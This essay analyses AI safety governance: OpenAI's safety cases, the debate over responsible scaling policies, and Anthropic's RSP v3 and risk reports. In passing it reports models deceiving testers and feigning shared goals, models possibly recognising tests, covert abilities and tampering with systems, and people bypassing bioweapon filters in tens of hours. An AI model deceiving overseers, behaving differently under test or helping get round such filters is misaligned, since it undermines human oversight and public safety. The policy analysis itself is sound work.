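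4. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing all the related runs.

The fourth step makes the case usefully falsifiable, because OpenAI says in advance what kind of discovery would count against its argument and what it would do next. How broadly to define such a discovery is disputable. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued that a model's attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. Otherwise a company could treat a run of blocked attempts as evidence that nothing was wrong. He also wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes, so that the power to stop a run wouldn't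 be limited to one level of management. He thought the guidelines would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but still not an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

The proposal does better on checking than on transparency. In 卜's account, internal oversight bodies can see the safety cases and auditors get enough access to verify them, while the public gets the findings of investigations into serious incidents. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reported that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026 to complement the safety cases. One of them, the AI safety organization Apollo Research, will assess claims that include "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use." One confirmed attempt would disprove this claim, but only someone with access to the company's records could find it.

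OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI has separate rules for release, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as one of the company's new processes. It said a model must now pass one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before public release.

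### Tests can't rule out a dangerous capability

All of these rules rely on tests, which can show that a model has an ability much more easily than that it lacks one. A model that fails today might succeed with a better prompt, more training or another tool. Far fewer people test a model than use it after release. As thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, no team, however skilled, can draw out every ability that internet users eventually will, so thresholds have to allow for abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

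Karnofsky replies that the rule can include a safety buffer. The developer puts the safeguards in place when tests suggest that a model is fairly near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has reached it. The simple question tests help because a model should be able to pass them well before it can do the dangerous task. Testers should also include people skilled at getting the best performance out of a model, with enough time and resources to do it.

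The sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy was a buffer of this kind. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that fell just short of triggering one test would reach at most two thirds of the dangerous level of effective compute before the next. Anthropic should then still have had time to stop. But this works only if dangerous abilities grow fairly predictably with effective compute and the tests trigger at the level Anthropic intended. A sudden jump in ability between two tests could use up the whole buffer.

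Hubinger thinks developers can reliably test whether a model could do something if it tried, as long as they give it extra training for the task and do careful engineering. In 2023, he thought nobody knew how to test reliably whether a model *would* try, for example whether it would try to persuade people not to shut it down. The lack of such a test matters little until models are capable of taking control from people, when it matters a great deal.

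Hubinger's solution is for rules to say openly that nobody yet knows what evidence would show such a powerful model to be safe, and for the developer to stop there until researchers understand models well enough to specify that evidence. A reader replied that rules should also require strong evidence against dangers nobody had thought of, and that a developer unable to estimate those dangers should pause until it could. Hubinger agreed, and said this was why he was optimistic about tests based on understanding how a model works, which might catch problems nobody had foreseen.

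A developer with no published rule has to rely on the same imperfect test evidence as one with a rule when it decides what to release, and outsiders can't see how large a margin it has left for error. If the developer publishes that margin in a rule, outsiders can at least argue that it is too small.

Karnofsky acknowledged the buffer's limits, writing that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely and that the approach is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. He described the work on these rules as "experimenting and prototyping", and warned that the rules might not be good enough to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if these arrived within a few years. He also did not expect voluntary rules to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, so he wanted governments to regulate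 developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

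## The case against explicit rules: written permission legitimizes the risk

Karnofsky thought voluntary rules were useful but insufficient. Others who worry about AI think the rules do harm. Simeon Campos published *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* in October 2023, a month after METR's proposal. He had spent most of that year working on AI standards at European and international standards bodies, and he expected the approach to be harmful by default. Connor Leahy and a co-author called Gabe, who want all progress towards AGI to stop, wrote more bluntly that responsible scaling policies were being "used to safety-wash scaling", meaning that the policies made scaling look safer than it is.

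These critics want governments to impose stricter rules or halt the development of more capable AI, so they aren't defending tacit risk compensation. They fear that a company's written permission makes the risk look acceptable, which makes government action harder to achieve. They make four claims.

1. A rule changes the default. A developer no longer has to show that a release is safe, and may go ahead unless a test shows that the model has crossed a threshold.
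2. A rule gives the developer an answer to its critics, which is that it followed its policy.
3. The safeguard named in the rule becomes the most that anyone does.
4. Governments copy the rule, and the risk that a company accepted becomes official.

### Campos's objections

In most dangerous industries, Campos wrote, an organization first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It then lists what could go wrong, estimates each risk and changes the project until the risks fall within the limit. For example, US reactor designs must meet a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years, and the rate at the best plants then running was about one in a million years.

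The first responsible scaling policies had no such number. Anthropic's policy said that a level 3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive in the real world by copying itself. Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If a model turned out to have this ability, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky. He made the same objection to one of METR's suggested thresholds, under which a model was dangerous if it made most people with a life sciences degree as good at developing a bioweapon as specialists with PhDs. Without a stated risk tolerance, he saw no way to tell whether a model that did this for only 10% of them would be acceptable.

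This objection matters for risk compensation because, if a developer writes a rule without stating how much risk it allows, outsiders can't tell whether the rule restrains the developer or describes what the developer would have done anyway.

But a number is also hard to check. If a company promises to keep the annual chance of a catastrophe below one in a thousand, ten years without one are almost no evidence that it kept the promise. An auditor can much more easily check whether a model passed half of a set of tasks. Campos replied to the worry about poor data that nuclear engineers began estimating the odds of accidents in the 1970s, when they understood those accidents badly, and got better with practice. His own figures show how rough the first estimates would be. He asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers for the annual chance that a level 3 system would cause human extinction,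 and several gave answers above 1%, up to 5%. At 1% a year, the chance over a decade is almost 10%, and at 5% it is 40%. These were informal answers from people he knew, so he proposed that an independent body choose a representative group of experts to make such estimates publicly.

He also thought the policies would miss dangers that nobody had listed. The engineers at Chernobyl hadn't thought their accident was possible. A developer that tests for a few named abilities could likewise overlook a danger that arises from a combination of abilities, and he found that the policies included no systematic search for such dangers.

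He also objected to the name "responsible scaling" because it implies that scaling will continue and that someone has found a responsible way to do it. He suggested "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead, and said that if the chance of catastrophe was 1%, the honest name would be "catastrophic scaling".

Campos also thought the approach left room for overpromising. METR described a framework that could in theory be very strict, but companies wrote much weaker policies, and supporters could defend those policies by pointing to the framework. When he objected, people told him that the policies were first versions and would become more ambitious. He asked them to name an industry that had tightened its rules this way within five years. Aviation had done it, but over decades and after many crashes.

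Events have given him a partial answer. Companies revised their policies often, but in both directions, as Anthropic's dropped pause commitment shows.

Campos most harshly criticized the escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause". It lets a company race ahead because it considers itself more responsible than its competitors, and he doubted that any company considers itself the bad guy. *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI* (Wasil, 2023) gives an example in which company A needs two years to work out how to control its system and believes that company B is only two months behind. Wasil expects company A to continue, and notes that both METR and Anthropic had said in advance that a developer might do so. METR's condition was that the developer admit the danger to the authorities. Campos thought this would deter very little, because a government that had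 left the problem to a company was unlikely to be paying attention.

Most of these objections are arguments for being more explicit. Campos wanted developers to tell people how large a risk they were being exposed to, and why. A company that announced a 1% annual chance of catastrophe would probably alarm people more than it reassured them. If so, today's rules may legitimize risk partly because they leave out such numbers.

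### Who has to prove what

In risk management as Campos describes it, a developer that can't show the risk is acceptable has failed. Under a threshold rule, a developer can benefit from not knowing the risk. Suppose a developer trains ten models, one of them dangerous, and its tests detect no danger in any of them. Under the rule, it releases all ten with ordinary safeguards. If it had to prove each model safe and its tests weren't good enough to do that, it would release none, and the public would lose the use of nine harmless models.

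Critics think the second arrangement is right when the danger is extinction. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. One of its supporters, commenting on *RSPs are pauses done right*, wrote that nobody should presume a pause will end, and that it should last until developers can show outside organizations that scaling is safe, which they may never do. A company that pauses until it believes scaling is safe faces the same competitive pressure to resume that it faced not to pause.

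Whether rules changed the default depends on what the default was. In 2023 most developers could release a model without showing anyone that it was safe. METR compared its proposal with this "business as usual", and by that standard a duty to test is a step towards proving safety. Critics compared it with the licensing or moratorium that governments might have imposed, so the requirement they said the rules weakened did not yet exist.

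Developers have sometimes treated doubt as a reason for caution. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for safety cases goes further and puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to continue training. So a written rule can place that burden on either side. The first claim is a fair criticism of rules that wait for a test to detect danger, but not of every explicit rule.

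### "We followed our policy"

A written rule lets a developer defend a risky release by saying that it complied, rather than having to defend the release on its merits. Compliance is a much narrower question, which helps employees who object to a weak safeguard but can equally help managers dismiss a worry that the policy doesn't mention. The looser the rule, the better this defence works, and a company that lowers its safeguards under an escape clause can still say that it followed its policy.

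Leahy and Gabe reported that this was already happening in politics. When they argued for stopping, people told them they were a minority even among those worried about AI, and that there was now an acceptable way to continue. They said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They largely blamed researchers who privately thought AI development should stop but publicly promoted responsible scaling, which they called lying.

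Several readers rejected that charge. One said that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another doubted that most people at those organizations agreed with Leahy and Gabe. If they didn't, their silence about a pause was ordinary disagreement.

Karnofsky did state his preference in *We're Not Ready*, published two days after Campos's critique. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on something like the current path. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making general AI more capable and on building more hardware for large training runs. Development would resume only in steps that carried a negligible risk of catastrophe, and he thought the pauses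 could plausibly add up to decades. He hoped that saying so would keep people from assuming that supporters of responsible scaling oppose anything stricter. One reader, who held a similar view, wondered how much Karnofsky's financial ties to AI companies explained why he still favoured company policies.

Karnofsky called those policies a "robustly good compromise" with people who saw things differently, and some critics objected to the word "compromise". The people he listed thought the risks were far-fetched, manageable, or less important than keeping the US ahead, so he was compromising only with people less worried than he was. One critic said that if someone wants to kill you, you don't negotiate over how many limbs they may take. Karnofsky answered that being a compromise counts in a proposal's favour but doesn't settle the matter, and that reaching agreement with people who wanted less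 caution was the most likely way to make progress.

That is a reasonable account of his tactics, but it doesn't answer the second claim. If politicians hear that worried experts and AI companies have agreed on a compromise, they may conclude that anyone who still objects is unreasonable, whatever the experts have written elsewhere. The evidence that this happened comes mostly from people who lost the argument. They are well placed to notice it, but they also have reason to blame the rules for a defeat that may have had other causes.

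### When the minimum becomes the maximum

With an explicit rule, a developer's staff know when they have done enough. A security team that wants more money can cite the rule until the company meets the standard, and after that others can cite it to argue for spending the money elsewhere. Critics of Anthropic's first policy noted that its security requirements for level 3 were a list of measures the company already knew how to implement. The company could carry on once it had implemented them. Defenders replied that Anthropic had promised to pause if a level 3 model arrived before the measures were ready.

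The extension of Trammell's model shows why the third claim is plausible and why it may not matter much. If a rule requires a 90% chance of survival, a developer that would like to take more risk chooses the capability level at which its chance is exactly 90%. The developer is then no safer than the rule requires, but the rule still helps a great deal if the developer would otherwise have accepted a much lower chance.

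The rule does harm only if the developer would have been more careful without it. Suppose S = 4, as before, but the developer starts with k = 3, so it is more afraid of a catastrophe. It chooses C = 1 and has a 78% chance of survival. It then publishes a rule permitting C = 3, and official permission makes its staff less afraid, so k falls to 1. The developer moves up to C = 3, and its chance of survival falls to 47%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured k or shown that a policy changes it. Psychology experiments on fines and moral licensing bear on whether people become less careful once they have permission.

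Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind its proposal, expected the opposite effect on developers. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he argued that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduces risk, because it creates urgency about key protections and makes a pause more likely if they can't be ready in time. This fits the hiring Anthropic described while preparing for level 3. His argument applies best while a company is still trying to meet the standard, whereas the critics are concerned with what happens afterwards. Settling the question would require comparing how much a company spends on safety before and after it meets its own requirements.

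### When governments copy the rule

Supporters and critics of the rules both expected governments to copy them. Hubinger wanted this, and in *RSPs are pauses done right* he set out a plan in which governments see the companies' policies working and base hard regulation on them. He thought voluntary commitments had historically been one of the best ways to shape regulation, because governments know what to do when 80% of an industry has promised to be careful and the other 20% is charging ahead. He also thought that political influence grows with each success, so a modest early law would make a stronger one easier to pass.

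Campos expected companies to lobby for a weak version by arguing that pausing was unrealistic and would hurt innovation. Weak and strict policies differ in technical details, and a legislator would struggle to tell them apart without numbers. The weak version would also be more attractive, since it seems to offer safety without sacrificing capability. He therefore wanted every such policy to begin with a warning that it wasn't fit to become public policy, and to link to measures that would be. METR made its edit about regulation the day after his critique appeared. On its page, METR now describes the policies as a first step for companies, not something designed for policymakers, and says it expects outsiders to want higher standards than developers impose on themselves.

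Karnofsky considered the danger fairly small. He wrote that if strict regulation had strong political support, people would treat the companies' policies as a minimum, and if it didn't, having conditional pauses in the industry's standards at all would be a major benefit. The weakness of this argument is that it treats political support as fixed, when the critics' point is that a reassuring policy reduces it. For example, a legislator who would have voted for a licensing agency may decide that the companies are already managing the risk.

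A defender who replied to Campos complained that he had spent nearly his whole essay showing that the policies were insufficient, which both sides accepted. They disagreed instead about whether an early, imperfect law makes a better one easier or harder to pass later. The defender expected many more chances to legislate as AI became more important to the economy. Campos thought there was very little time to update regulations before the risk became serious. Their disagreement about the fourth claim is therefore partly about how fast AI will improve. Several places now have laws that draw on company frameworks, so it's possible to check what legislators copied.

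### Warning signs that have already passed

A later criticism starts from the thresholds people would have chosen before the current companies and products existed. In 2020, a list of AI behaviors that should make developers stop might well have included appearing to deceive people or pretending to share the developers' goals. Models have since done both, at least in tests, and developers didn't stop. Supporters of "retroactive if-then commitments" say we should act as if we had promised in 2020 to stop at these warning signs. Developers would pause at least until safety researchers agreed on what protections the signs call for, and would resume once those protections were in place.

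The argument helps explain how a threshold can move without anyone deciding to move it. A behaviour that sounds alarming as a hypothetical usually arrives in a clumsy form, in a product that millions of people already use. A developer can then say that the real danger is the next step, such as a model that can also copy its own weights out of the company, and can make the same claim about a further step when that one arrives.

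But nobody made these promises in 2020. A critic who compiles the list today knows what has happened since and can choose conditions that models have met. People writing in 2020 would have chosen other conditions, some of which may have been poor signs of danger. A model that deceives a tester in an artificial exercise may still be far too weak to cause a catastrophe, and learning this is a legitimate reason to revise a threshold. But it is hard to tell whether a developer relaxed a threshold because it learned something like this or because the threshold was inconvenient. A developer could make this easier by stating, whenever it relaxes a threshold, what it has learned since choosing it.

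The proposed condition for resuming is also extremely hard to meet, because safety researchers disagree about a great deal and might take many years to agree on the right protections. People who think a long pause is necessary have reason to like this.

This argument also gives a reason to write rules down. The 2020 thresholds were easy to pass quietly because nobody had published them. If a company had, its critics could have identified the date it broke its commitment. But a company that writes its rules after warning signs appear is likely to treat those signs as normal. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, when it already had a model on the market, and set the threshold for stronger safeguards above what that model could do.

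### What would have happened without the rules

The whole case depends on what would have happened if developers had never published these rules, which we can't observe. The rules did harm only if, without them, developers would have shown more restraint or governments would have regulated more strictly. If developers would have built and released the same systems anyway, the rules at worst wasted some effort.

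The premise looks weak for developers. The leading developers didn't pause when an open letter called for it in March 2023, six months before METR proposed responsible scaling policies, so the policies can't have been the reason. Wasil's own argument, that a company in a race can't realistically stop for two years, also implies that it wouldn't have stopped without a policy either. A critic could still say that the policies prevented smaller acts of restraint, such as a delay of a few months or a stronger filter.

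The argument is more plausible for governments. In late 2023 they were only beginning to decide what to do about AI, and supporters of the policies were promoting them around the UK's AI safety summit. Wasil listed three stricter options: a global cap on the computing power used to develop a system, a US licensing agency with emergency powers, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. One reader of *We're Not Ready* thought surveys showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced pause. Another doubted that this support would last if the pause also covered hardware, which could effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia and eliminate a great many jobs.

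Karnofsky worried that a campaign for a full pause would produce a partial one. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A ban might cover large training runs but not better algorithms or new hardware, so progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He thought a US moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support. He thought it would be bad if it was imposed by executive orders, with spotty enforcement and a good chance that the next president would overturn it. So even if the rules displaced an attempt at a pause, this would count against them only if the attempt would have produced one of the better kinds of pause.

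Several kinds of evidence could support the premise. Company records might show that managers planned to delay a model or add a stronger safeguard, then dropped the plan because the policy didn't require it. Drafts of a bill might show that legislators removed a licensing requirement and cited the companies' frameworks as the reason. An experiment could test whether people who read about a company's safety policy are reassured and want less AI regulation than people who don't read about it, though researchers would still have to show that legislators respond the same way. Comparing companies that have frameworks with companies that don't would be less informative, because the more cautious companies were probably the first to write one.

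## The case for publishing risk judgements without a binding rule

Karnofsky, who gave the most detailed example of an if-then rule in 2024, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. A month later he began pushing the company to replace its own rule with something looser. He led the work on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaces Anthropic's promise to stop whenever its safeguards fall short with a promise to publish how large the company thinks the risks are and why it is going ahead anyway.

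In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the change. He thinks a company's promise to pause does little good and some harm, but that public risk assessments are worth keeping and improving.

### What Anthropic dropped and what replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. The promise is also missing from the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Three things have replaced it.

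- Industry-wide recommendations set out what every leading developer should do at each capability threshold. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" and lists its own, often weaker, plans beside them. For example, once AI can automate AI research, it thinks every developer should have a strong argument that even a powerful state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans for that point include ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, and published findings.
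- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress.
- Risk Reports come out every three to six months. They cover all the models Anthropic has released and any internal models that it thinks pose significantly greater risks. Each report estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it.

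Anthropic still makes a few firmer promises. It says it will keep protections at least as strong as its current level 3 ones, and that it will delay development in some situations, depending on what competitors are doing.

Anthropic's official reason for the change is that one company's pause could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Karnofsky agrees, but much of his argument is about the old rule's effects inside the company. Those effects would matter even for a developer with no rivals close behind it.

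### How a costly rule can distort a risk assessment

People generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed thieves once its models reached the next thresholds. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such strong security in that time unless the company paused, potentially for years, or slowed down almost as much.

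Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged Anthropic, and he thought the public would gain little from it. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he didn't want the people assessing the risk to work under that pressure.

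Suppose a company thinks its model has crossed a threshold with probability q. Declaring this triggers a pause that costs the company K. If it keeps quiet and the model has crossed, it eventually loses L through an accident or a scandal. A company that cares only about its own losses will declare when q × L is greater than K, or equivalently when q is greater than K/L.

If L is 100 and the company loses 60 by pausing, it won't declare a danger until it is 60% sure. If declaring only means publishing an awkward report, and the company loses 5 by doing so, it will declare at 5%. Outsiders hear about the danger much earlier with the report, but the company never has to pause, whereas the binding rule produces a pause whenever the company is more than 60% sure.

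The LessWrong commenter aysja drew the opposite conclusion from Karnofsky's account. Aysja argued that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to misjudge its own risks, we should doubt that the company can govern itself, and that Anthropic had responded by binding itself to even less. Karnofsky replied that he meant the psychological pressure that makes anyone reluctant to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives.

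That may well be true, but some pressure remains even without the pause. A report that a model is dangerous could still frighten customers, regulators and investors, and Anthropic has since become a listed company. In the example, K falls but doesn't reach zero.

### Rules written too early

Karnofsky's second argument is that a rule written years ahead may require the wrong thing. Anthropic had already found this with several precise requirements in its first policy. It changed three of them in October 2024, according to its policy's changelog.

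- It stopped treating early signs that a model could copy itself and survive as an automatic trigger for level 3, because it decided that this ability didn't call for such strong protections at the level it had originally chosen.
- It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter one had made teams test often rather than well.
- It dropped the sixfold safety margin, because nobody knew enough about testing to say how large the margin should be.

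These are sensible reasons, and Anthropic published them. But all three changes also gave the company more freedom, so we would expect them both from a developer that was learning and from one that found its rule inconvenient.

The security requirements caused a different problem. People disagreed about whether the level 3 standard required Anthropic to stop even sophisticated employees with authorized access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky considers that goal unrealistic in the time available and thinks Anthropic probably met the weaker interpretation without some of its most laborious measures. He worries that the focus on protecting weights took effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company more secure in general.

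Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's rule worked best on the filters that stop people getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers had to build the filters, and other staff had to fit them into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and get partner companies to run the filters too. Many of these people had other priorities. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have built such robust filters without something very like its policy, though he isn't sure they were worth all the effort.

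People disagree about how robust these filters are. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that a determined person could get round any company's filters in about ten hours, which would hardly slow down someone building a biological weapon. He cited an example, but one of the people behind it clarified that it involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's strongest protections didn't cover at the time. His team later bypassed the biological filters too, in about 40 hours of work, and the hole was then fixed.

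Karnofsky concludes that a public goal is most useful when it is ambitious but achievable. He says, by analogy, that he would run five kilometres faster by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record. Anthropic based the old policy's goals on what would make the risk low, whether or not anyone could achieve them. For the Roadmap, it asked the people who would do the work whether they thought the goals were possible.

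This is a good way to get work done, but a deployment rule is supposed to determine whether safeguards are strong enough for the model they protect, and achievable safeguards may still be far too weak. That gap was a reason to stop under the old policy, but the new one calls for reporting it instead.

### Between low risk and high risk

Karnofsky's third argument concerns what he calls the "grey zone". He and METR had originally imagined that the risk would be acceptable until a developer crossed a single line, after which the developer could show the world that AI was dangerous, and governments might act.

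The evidence turned out to be much less clear. More than nine months after turning on its level 3 protections as a precaution, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite extensive work, including a large randomized trial.

Suppose we call an annual chance of catastrophe low if it's below 0.1% and high if it's above 5%, and the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.01% to 10%. The developer can't show that the risk is low or that it is high. With the same evidence, it would have to pause under a rule to stop unless the risk is shown to be low, but could release the model under a rule to continue unless the risk is shown to be high. Readers of a published threshold will miss this if they assume that a model on the safe side of it is safe, or that one on the other side is known to be dangerous.

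Karnofsky expects AI companies to spend a long time in this range. He thinks a company that paused alone then would look deluded and alarmist. Its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He has a private document about when a pause would be a good idea, which Habryka urged him to publish, but he has little confidence that anyone could write those conditions into a reliable rule.

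Critics think the same uncertainty calls for more caution. One of them, aysja, argued that if nobody can measure the risk well enough to persuade other people, no company knows whether it is acting safely either. This is the earlier dispute about who has to prove what, and the grey zone doesn't settle it. The answer matters a lot because most decisions over the next few years may fall in the grey zone.

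Another commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, objected that Karnofsky treats political will as something that happens to Anthropic, when its chief executive could help create it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky does agree that "we can't leave this up to the companies", but one reader complained that he had buried such an important sentence two-thirds of the way through a long post.

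### The dispute over trust

Much of the anger about version 3.0 came from people who thought Anthropic had already promised to pause. Anthropic could always revise the policy, but Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. He also cites an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had only been explaining where the lines were, and hadn't claimed they would never move.

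Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks this exchange is a bad example. But he agrees that many employees in 2023 and 2024, including himself, made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, which he calls poor judgement. He felt something like grief for the spirit of the first policy, but he considers the new one a substantial improvement.

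The impression mattered if people acted on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the researchers who described the dangerous valley, said Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He said its aim on regulation had been to make if-then laws more likely by showing that such rules worked. Karnofsky suspected there was some truth in such complaints but had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on those promises.

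Habryka gave one fairly specific example. He had long thought that no AI company could keep out state-backed hackers without drastic measures, and he says Anthropic employees dismissed this. When he told other people that China would steal the weights of any powerful American model, some replied that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. If he remembers these conversations correctly, a promise Anthropic couldn't keep made racing China look safer than it was. Critics of written rules fear this effect, but here the harm came from the strictness of the promise, and a looser one might have misled fewer people.

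He still thinks Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, which he considers unworkable, but he believes a company should be held accountable for breaking its promises even when keeping them would be a mistake. thezvi largely agrees. He thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, and says the company should now describe itself as "intending" to do things, since it has shown that it will withdraw a commitment when it changes its mind. One commenter was astonished that people had written such long replies without mentioning the obvious financial conflicts of interest of Karnofsky and Anthropic's chief executive.

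This loss of trust is awkward for the third view, because publishing judgements relies on trust more than following a rule does. Readers can compare what a company did with a firm rule, but with a published judgement they mostly have to trust that the company is reporting its evidence fairly. Karnofsky would say that it's easier for a company to be honest when honesty doesn't force it to shut down, and he is probably right, though outsiders have to take his word for how hard it was to be honest when it could.

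### Three options for Anthropic

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but later came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options.

1. It could keep the commitment and actually pause when its safeguards weren't ready. It would then fall behind and, in its own view, lose the ability to do useful safety research.
2. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came. This would encourage it to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot.
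3. It could drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more about the risks.

They preferred the third option, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Karnofsky had considered a version of the second option, in which Anthropic would keep the old policy until it needed the escape clause. He feared that using the clause would alarm nobody and teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

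But the third option keeps some of the incentive that makes the second unattractive. Anthropic can still justify a release partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. It has to make this argument openly, and if the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These checks are useful, but the company still gains from finding that its own contribution is small.

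A fourth option is to keep a binding rule but make its consequence much milder. Suppose that crossing a threshold led only to a 60-day delay while outsiders examined the model, and that the delay meant a loss of 15 for the company in the earlier example. The company would then declare that it had crossed the threshold once it was 15% sure, much sooner than under the old rule, and everyone could see whether it had waited the 60 days. Williams and Freund suggest some other fairly undemanding commitments, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability level. Karnofsky's point about incentives is therefore a good argument against a pause of several years, but a much weaker one against having any binding consequence.

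Williams and Freund still worry that, without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models whose risks are unacceptable, and that a report admitting this won't alarm people as much as a pause would. They also worry that other companies may copy the weaker promises but not the reports. They think Anthropic's own argument about collective action requires it to push harder for regulation. The company has since circulated a draft federal bill intended to let the US Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi called the bill too weak to justify overriding state laws.

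### What outsiders gain and lose

Of the three properties of a good rule, transparency has clearly improved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its case about misaligned models into separate claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also lists ways the case could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. A reader who rejects one claim can see how much of the argument depends on it.

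Anthropic also disclosed in the report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded its verdict from February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The policy requires the company to report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from its earlier description. A developer without that duty could have turned the filters back on without disclosing the lapse.

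SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model and raised its rating for one category of risk from "very low" to "low" after several security incidents. That category includes models tampering with an organization's systems.

This evidence is still hard to check because nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. The company must obtain an outside review only if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out so much that outsiders couldn't judge the risk. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at other times. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi notes that METR has questioned the methodology of a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk is low.

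The greatest loss has been in falsifiability. Anthropic can still break promises about procedure, such as publishing on time, disclosing that it has removed something from a report, and showing the full text to at least 200 employees. It can also miss a goal on the Roadmap. In February it set a goal of finding ways round its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal on 6 October 2026. The goal was clear and had a deadline, but Anthropic judged the result itself, and missing the goal would not have delayed any model.

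Even the remaining thresholds are hard to define precisely. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. In July it clarified that models would not meet the second test if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors fully offset the gain. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That supports Karnofsky's doubts about precise rules, but it also leaves the company a lot of room to decide what its rule means.

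### Candour and permission

Anthropic promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. Suppose Anthropic concludes in a future report that AI systems like its own create a 5% chance of catastrophe, and that withdrawing its models would lower this only to 4.9%. If it used that small difference to justify continuing, it would have to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It could then proceed, and if every other leading developer published a similar report and did the same, the risk would still be 5%.

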